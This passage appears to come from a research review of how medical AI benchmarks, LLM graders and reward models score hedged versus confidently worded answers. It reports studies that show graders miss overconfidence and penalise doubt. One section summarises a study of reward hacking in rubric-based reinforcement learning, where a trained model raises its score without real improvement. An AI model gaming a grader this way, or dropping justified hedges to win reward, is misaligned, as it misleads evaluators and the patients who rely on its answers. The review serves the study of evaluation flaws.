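The uncertainty score doesn't measure confident errors. The accuracy scale mainly rewards a detailed description of the lesion, and a wrong list of diagnoses with a strong description scores higher than the right diagnosis without one. *IMCBench* therefore doesn't report how often the models gave a wrong diagnosis without expressing doubt. It shows that a benchmark for medical images can take marks off for missing doubt, but not how many confident errors such a rule would catch.

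### ClinDEF includes doubt but requires a diagnosis

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ClinDEF*, give doubt a place in a test without images. The model plays a doctor who can question a simulated patient and order tests, whose results arrive as text. A language model then rates the conversation on seven dimensions:

quality score = Σ *w* × *S*

Here *S* is the rating on one dimension, *w* is its weight, and the seven weights add up to 1. The dimensions cover exploring the main complaint, taking a full history, linking evidence to conclusions, justifying tests, weighing alternative diagnoses, reaching a correct diagnosis, and diagnostic uncertainty, which is the "responsible acknowledgment and management of diagnostic ambiguity". If the weights were equal, diagnostic uncertainty would make up a seventh of the score, less than half its share in *IMCBench*.

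The rules of the conversation limit what a model can do when it is uncertain. It can only ask a question, order a test or state a diagnosis. It can't conclude that the evidence is insufficient or refer the patient to a specialist. Only a diagnosis ends the conversation successfully, and a model that hasn't given one after 15 turns fails the case.

Tang and colleagues report diagnostic accuracy, which ranged from 48% to 73% across the 15 models, separately from the quality score. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still see no penalty for sounding certain. Rubrics that include doubt commonly have this limitation, because the criterion has an effect only if people use the score that contains it.

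### Removing doubt often leaves the score unchanged

The most direct way to test whether physicians' rubrics penalise missing doubt is to change only the doubt an answer expresses and grade it again. Farrow and colleagues did this in September 2026 as part of a larger experiment on medical errors. They used only text, so it is an assumption that the results apply to images.

OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three benchmarks. Another model then inserted one error into each answer and left the rest alone. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. Software checked the size of each edit, and a language model checked that the error was the intended type and could affect the patient's care. A grader then scored the original and altered answers separately, using the benchmark's own rubric.

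Overconfidence is the error type closest to missing doubt. Farrow and colleagues define it as unwarranted confidence about a diagnosis or a future outcome, such as "The condition is definitely cancer." Omission is a different error and means that the answer lacks a critical step, instruction or safeguard. It shows how rubrics score answers that leave out something important, although a missing hedge doesn't count as an omission.

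| Benchmark | Error | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Overconfidence | 73 | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% |
| HealthBench | Omission | 226 | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% |
| LiveMedBench | Overconfidence | 171 | 9.3% | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMedBench | Omission | 237 | 16.9% | 76.4% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | Overconfidence | 48 | 2.1% | 93.7% | 4.1% |
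| HealthBench Professional | Omission | 157 | 9.6% | 87.9% | 2.6% |

On HealthBench, adding false certainty to an answer lowered its score in fewer than one case in five and raised it in about one in ten. On the other two benchmarks, the overconfident answer scored higher than the original slightly more often than it scored lower. None of the three results for overconfidence differs clearly from chance. The rubrics penalised some other errors much more reliably. When an answer wrongly told a patient to wait instead of seeking care, the original scored higher on HealthBench 73% of the time.

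These figures depend only on which answer scored higher, so a one-point difference counts the same as a ten-point difference. They also vary a little with the model that inserts the errors. When DeepSeek-V3.2 inserted them, all three graders that Farrow and colleagues tried detected overconfidence on HealthBench slightly more often than chance. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.60. The penalty for false certainty is therefore probably small, but not zero.

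Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors and medical students, judged whether a sample of the inserted errors could change a patient's diagnosis or care. For overconfidence, two-thirds of the ratings were "yes", but the two reviewers of each answer agreed on only three of the nine answers. An evaluator could reasonably argue that some of the overconfidence was too mild for a rubric to penalise. That argument doesn't work for omissions, where 94% of the ratings were "yes" and most pairs still got the same score under the rubrics.

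### Why the rubrics miss it

Farrow and colleagues then checked whether the HealthBench rubrics had a criterion that could detect each error. Three language models labelled every criterion written for a specific question as relevant or irrelevant to the inserted error. The share of questions with no relevant criterion was 79% for overconfidence, 35% for omissions and 24% for wrongly telling a patient to wait.

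Physicians can usually foresee that a patient with chest pain needs urgent care, and write a criterion for it. They have a harder time foreseeing which statements a model might make with too much certainty. For images, a physician would similarly have to guess which shadow on a chest X-ray a future model will misread.

Writing more criteria doesn't solve the problem. On HealthBench, questions with longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but the extra differences often went the wrong way. When the two scores differed, the original answer scored higher 88% of the time with the shortest rubrics and 68% with the longest. Irrelevant criteria mostly add noise, because a grader may judge the same sentence differently on two occasions.

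The obvious remedy is to add a criterion that describes the fault. Farrow and colleagues turned each of their 13 definitions into a criterion worth −7 points and had GPT-4.1 apply it.

| Inserted error | Altered answers in which the grader found it | Original answers in which the grader found it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.6% | 1.1% |
| Needless urgency | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong treatment | 61.8% | 0.0% |
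| Overconfidence | 15.1% | 1.4% |
| Omission | 2.2% | 0.0% |

Even when the rubric explicitly deducted points for overconfidence, the grader found it in only about one in seven altered answers. At that rate, the −8 for false certainty in the knee example would seldom apply, and the unhedged reply would usually keep its 0.30. The result comes from one grader, one wording and a small sample of 73 answers, but it is good evidence that a general criterion against overconfidence can't be relied on without testing.

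The grader probably struggles to penalise missing doubt because it has to judge how much confidence the evidence justifies. It can easily detect the word "definitely", but the word is fine when the diagnosis is certain. High detection rates can also mislead, because a grader may flag real material as well as invented material. This grader flagged 29 of 30 real studies published after 2024 as invented, often because it treated their dates as being in the future.

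A more specific criterion would leave the grader less to judge. For "States that this view cannot exclude a fracture", the grader only has to find a particular statement, because the physician who wrote the criterion has already decided that the doubt is justified. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues used pairs of answers to medical research questions to compare a general rubric of 12 criteria with detailed rubrics that named the expected facts. The detailed rubrics helped graders tell right answers from wrong ones.

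On the hardest pairs, GPT-4.1 scored the right answer higher 51% of the time with the general rubric and 77% with the detailed ones. With the general rubric, the smaller Qwen3-14B scored the wrong answer higher 47% of the time and the right answer higher only 26%. Wrong answers in these pairs even scored higher on general qualities such as relevance. Farrow and colleagues attribute this to the answers being confidently wrong. The detailed rubrics had an unusual advantage, though, because the model that wrote them was given text that largely revealed the answers.

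It is still unclear whether specific criteria work equally well for doubt. In the HealthBench experiment, only 23 specific criteria, from 13 questions, were relevant to an inserted overconfidence error. They barely distinguished the altered answers from the originals, but 13 questions are too few to rule out a useful effect.

Farrow and colleagues also tried checking claims against web searches, using 36 pairs in which the rubric had given the overconfident answer and the original the same score. The checker marked the overconfident claim as unsupported in 25 pairs, but it also marked the original claim as unsupported in 16. For an X-ray, this method could check general medical statements but not claims about what the image shows. To check those, a person or a model would have to read the image again.

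### What happens when developers train on rubrics

Developers also use rubrics in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A grader that misses false certainty makes benchmark scores misleading, and in training it also rewards the model for overconfident answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with text questions from medicine and science. Reward hacking means that a model learns to raise its score without improving in the way the score should measure. They define the reward for an answer as:

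reward = (positive points earned + negative points avoided) / all points at stake

This formula counts negative points by their absolute value, so a reply that avoids a criterion worth −8 earns 8 points. In the knee example, with all four criteria, the unhedged reply earns 6 of 28 points (0.21) and the hedged one earns 18 (0.64). If the plan is also wrong, the scores are 0 and 0.43. The formula therefore still separates the two replies when everything else in them is wrong, and it doesn't need a floor at 0.

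Every criterion in the training data had a positive weight, so a false claim could lose points only if it caused the answer to miss something the rubric asked for. Under such a rubric, a model can keep adding confident claims, some of which may match a criterion.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked whether the answers met those criteria. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

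On medical questions, the share of the weak grader's new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training, while the stronger grader's share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader's scores kept rising long after scores from the three checking models had mostly levelled off. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

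Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 wrong credits by what the grader had overlooked. The examples below are invented and adapt each type of error to a criterion about doubt on a chest X-ray.

| What went wrong | Share of wrong credits | How it could hide missing doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The answer met only one of two requirements | 32.9% | The criterion asks for "pneumonia" and "a second X-ray", and the answer gives only the diagnosis |
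| The answer was merely on the right topic | 21.1% | The answer discusses image quality but doesn't say that it limits this reading |
| The grader inferred something the answer never stated | 17.9% | The grader assumes that "see your doctor" implies doubt about the diagnosis |
| The main claim was there, but a required reason, contrast or qualifier was missing | 16.6% | The criterion asks for "probably pneumonia", and the answer says "pneumonia" |
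| The grader accepted a related but different idea | 8.3% | The answer warns about side effects instead of the uncertain diagnosis |
| The answer gave too few items from a required list | 3.1% | The criterion asks for three alternative diagnoses, and the answer gives one |

The 16.6% is the closest figure to a rate of missing hedges, but it also includes missing reasons and contrasts. It is a share of the wrong credits, not of all the credits graders gave, so it doesn't mean that graders overlook one missing hedge in six. But missing doubt could also fall under several of the other types, as the examples show.

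Both graders made nearly the same mix of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. A better grader would therefore make fewer mistakes, but it would probably still give some answers credit for doubt they never expressed.

A stronger grader also can't apply a criterion that the rubric lacks. Even after the model was trained with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubrics preferred it to the original, while judges who rated the answers without rubrics preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but the judges without rubrics rated them lower for factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. The rubrics mostly rewarded including particular content, so the model learned to include more of it. If developers want a model to leave out claims it can't support, or at least hedge them, the rubric has to deduct points for unsupported claims stated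 without hedging.

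## How graders react to hedged and unhedged wording

Even with a good rubric, a grader may penalise an answer for containing a hedge, which teaches models to stop hedging. It may also fail to penalise an answer for lacking one, which gives models no reason to start. In text-only tests, LLM graders often penalise hedging, accepting unhedged errors more readily than hedged ones. Nobody seems to have run the same tests on answers about medical images.

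### What a grader should do in each case

An answer can be right or wrong, and either hedged or unhedged. A grader scoring only correctness should ignore the hedging. A grader scoring calibration can rank the four combinations by Brier score, from best to worst: right and unhedged, right and hedged, wrong and hedged, wrong and unhedged. The table treats an unhedged answer as 90% confident and a hedged one as 60% confident.

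| Answer | Grader of correctness | Grader of calibration (Brier penalty) |
|---|---|---|
| Right and plain | Accept | 0.01 |
| Right and hedged | Accept | 0.16 |
| Wrong and hedged | Reject | 0.36 |
| Wrong and plain | Reject | 0.81 |

A grader that assesses calibration may therefore score an unhedged correct answer higher than a hedged one without discouraging honest doubt, because it penalises unhedged errors much more heavily than hedged ones.

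A grader that scores only correctness gives a wrong answer the same mark whether or not it is hedged, so it does not penalise missing expressions of uncertainty. A grader that rejects hedged errors more often than unhedged ones rewards the model for leaving uncertainty out.

### The EMBER experiment

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that appears to be the first controlled test of how graders react to hedged and unhedged wording. It uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to general-knowledge questions, which humans had marked right or wrong. GPT-4o wrote two more versions of each answer, one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" and one with a confident phrase such as "I am confident that". These phrases came from the 20 most common of each kind in language models' output, and human annotators corrected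 unnatural wording.

Five LLM graders saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and marked that version right or wrong. The table shows how often they accepted GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong.

| Grader | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
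| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Llama-3-8B accepted unhedged errors about four times as often as the same errors with a hedge. It also accepted unhedged wrong answers more often than hedged correct ones. A developer who used it to grade GPT-4 on these questions would measure 42% accuracy with hedges and 88% without them, although the answers contained the same facts.

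Larger graders were generally less sensitive to hedging, but they were not immune. Under GPT-4o's grading, GPT-4's accuracy would have been 64% with hedges and 81% without. The drop was smaller for the Bing chatbot's answers, where GPT-4o accepted 88.9% of correct answers without hedges and 82.3% with them. GPT-4-turbo was the exception and accepted GPT-4's hedged answers slightly more often than the unhedged ones. Most graders also accepted fewer answers with "I am confident that" than plain ones.

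Some of the answers labelled wrong were probably right. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, rechecked a sample from the collection that supplied EMBER's answers, and estimate that about 30% of those marked incorrect are factually correct. In one EMBER example, the question is who plays a character's boyfriend in a television series. The answer names the role and the actor, but is labelled wrong against a reference answer that gives only the role. Such labels make the graders look more lenient towards unhedged errors than they are. They can't explain the effect of hedging, because the hedged and unhedged versions of an answer have the same label.

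The kind of hedge matters more. Some hedged answers begin with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a grader might reasonably treat as a refusal. All these hedges cast doubt on the whole answer without giving a reason, unlike "this view cannot exclude a hairline fracture".

### Human graders given the same task

The researchers also gave 100 of the questions to nine people, three of whom graded the plain versions, three the confident ones and three the hedged ones. The graders were 87.3% accurate on both the plain and confident versions and 87.0% accurate on the hedged ones, a difference of about one verdict in 300.

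Human graders therefore seem able to ignore hedges when they have a reference answer and instructions to judge correctness. However, the paper reports only their overall accuracy. If hedges had made the graders stricter, they would have rejected more right answers but also more wrong ones, and the effects on accuracy would partly have cancelled out. A shift as large as Llama-3-8B's would still have been visible, because most of the answers were right.

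### Graders of 2025 and 2026

The graders in EMBER are now old. The closest repetition with recent graders is *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which studied reviews of research papers. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a hedged version of each of 504 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with instructions not to change the scientific content. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 1.5 in the originals. Six LLM graders then scored each version separately from 1 to 10.

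| Grader | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Average score, confident / hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

All six graders favoured the confident versions. The average differences were small, and GPT-5.5 gave both versions the same score 72% of the time. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version.

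Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested three graders, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, by changing only the hedges or only the phrases of certainty. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three. Removing phrases of certainty had a clear effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In EMBER, hedges also had the larger effect on most graders.

The conclusion that graders reward confident rhetoric regardless of content is a little too strong. A hedged claim is weaker, so a reviewer could fairly give less credit to a paper that says its method "appears" to work. The experiment also had no answer key, so it can't show whether the graders accepted errors. It does show that graders were still biased against hedges in 2026.

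*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) found a larger difference in an experiment on job interviews. The researchers wrote hedged and confident answers to 100 interview questions, keeping the content equivalent, and had seven LLMs rate them on a five-point scale. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, and every model rated the confident ones higher. The abstract gives the hedged ratings as 25.6% lower, but these averages put them about 20% lower.

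The models' explanations seldom made it obvious that hedging had lowered a score. Across six of the models, complaints about missing detail appeared in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones, although the content was equivalent. A developer reading them might therefore conclude that a grader had penalised the content when it had penalised the hedging. Employers may legitimately want confident candidates, so these scores are weaker evidence of a fault than EMBER's right-or-wrong verdicts.

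A well-known weakness of older LLM graders is that they change their verdicts when two answers swap places. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) didn't test hedging, but they found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that LLM graders from 2026 hardly change their verdicts after a swap.

### When there is no reference answer

Wording may influence a grader more when there is no reference answer, because the grader has to work out which answer is right. In a second EMBER test, also without reference answers, graders chose between a right and a wrong response to each of 823 instructions. Llama-3-8B chose the right response 77.0% of the time when both were plain, but only 46.8% of the time when only the right one had a hedge. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 93.3% to 88.3%.

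Llama-3-70B, which had barely reacted to hedges on right answers when it had a reference, fell from 88.5% to 72.0%. The researchers also had it compare responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, where both, one or neither might be right. It preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% when those responses were hedged. A leaderboard based on such comparisons could rank a better model below a weaker one for expressing doubt.

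Graders can also be confident when they choose the wrong answer. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 350 pairs of answers, one right and one subtly wrong. The best model was right on 77.4% of the pairs. GPT-4o was right on 49.7%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39. Some models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the scoring probably counted inconsistent verdicts as failures.

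Graders with reference answers tend to make the opposite mistake. In an early set of 624 answers, Feng and colleagues found that an LLM grader with a list of reference answers rejected 66 right answers and accepted only 5 wrong ones. References therefore seem to make graders less likely to accept wrong answers, but more likely to reject right answers that the list omits. These experiments used different questions and tasks, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the reference itself.

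### People's preferences and reward models

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. They first train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A bias against answers that express doubt, at either stage, can make the chatbot hedge less.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked for a bias against hedging in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. The study found no similar preference for phrases of certainty.

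That difference is small, and hedged answers may have lost because they were worse in other ways. The reward model's scores differed much more, averaging 4.03 for plain statements and −1.86 for hedges. But the researchers gave it only the opening of each reply, such as "I think it's", without an answer, so this is poor evidence of how it would score a complete reply.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on complete answers, with no reference answer. Its ideal order matches the Brier order above. The hedge was "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The table shows results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, before and after a correction to the reward model.

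| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beat the same answer without a hedge | Hedged right answer beat a plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% → 48.9% | 46.0% → 50.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% → 82.9% | 30.9% → 78.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% → 69.7% | 55.6% → 79.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% → 80.4% | 56.8% → 81.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% → 47.1% | 46.3% → 73.0% |

Ideally, both columns would be close to 100%. Before the correction, the three Skywork models nearly always scored the unhedged error higher than the hedged one. Hedging the right answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across four sets of questions. Fein and colleagues state that all five models significantly preferred unhedged errors, but AllenAI's model preferred the hedged error 62.6% of the time on one set.

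To correct the bias, the researchers compared each model's internal numbers for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, found the direction in which they differed, and removed it. On MMLU questions where the models had already ranked the right answer first, they still preferred its plain version 58% to 75% of the time, but this fell to between 34% and 50% where they had ranked it wrongly. Much of the bias is therefore separate from the models' knowledge of the subject, and developers can reduce it without new preference ratings.

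Stated confidence has a similar effect. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models rated the same reply higher when it came with a high confidence score than with a low one, even when the reply was the worse one in its original pair.

Readers also take plain answers as confident. In another experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people saw hard questions about capital cities and the opening words of a chatbot's reply, then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening had a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A missing hedge can therefore mislead readers even when the model never claims to be certain.

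### Do the results apply to medical images?

Most hedges in these experiments contained no information about the subject. But the hedged reply in the knee X-ray case mentions a possible hairline fracture, so a grader whose answer key is "fracture" might accept it even though it favours the wrong reading. A hedge about a specific finding could therefore raise the score of a wrong answer, the opposite of what usually happened in EMBER.

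Whether the grader can interpret the image also matters. Many automatic graders of chest X-ray reports only compare the text with a radiologist's report. They can probably detect missing doubt only if the radiologist expressed it, and the radiologist's style affects the score in other ways. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote such reference reports without changing their clinical meaning. In one example, a model's report missed a small nodule. The grading model GREEN scored the report 0.833 against the original reference and 0 against a version that summarised the normal findings more briefly. The researchers also replaced hedges with others of about the same strength, such as "concerning for" with "worrisome for", but never removed the doubt.

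A VLM grader that sees the image may misread it just as the graded model did, since the systems in ClinEdge often made the same mistakes. It would then accept an unhedged wrong answer and might penalise a justified hedge. Declining to grade would be better, but *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether automated graders can recognise when they lack a basis for judgement.

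Evaluators could use one grader to compare the diagnosis with a key and another to rate only how certain the wording sounds, then use software to count the answers that are wrong and sound certain. Rating certainty seems feasible. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini ranked chest X-ray texts by certainty and placed those with words such as "could" and "possibly" lowest. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a prompt that rates assertiveness from 0 to 1. That prompt gives the maximum score to replies that avoid answering the question, so evaluators would have to remove abstentions first. Neither grader has to judge whether doubt is justified, a task that probably made overconfidence so hard to detect in the rubric tests by Farrow and colleagues.

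Little is known about how clinicians react to hedging. A search of preprints found no study in which clinicians scored the same answer about an image with and without a hedge, although medical journals may contain one. The clinicians who checked *IMCBench* didn't rate its handling of uncertainty.

The nearest evidence comes from clinicians editing notes that AI drafted from conversations with patients. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 sections of these drafts with the final versions. In the passages that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections gained a hedge where there had been none, and 3,135 lost all their hedges. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly".

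This suggests that clinicians don't object to hedges, but it is weak evidence that they want more of them. The reworded passages were also longer, and the published averages imply that hedges rose only from about 29 to 30 per 1,000 words. The list of hedges included "or" and "if", which often express no doubt.
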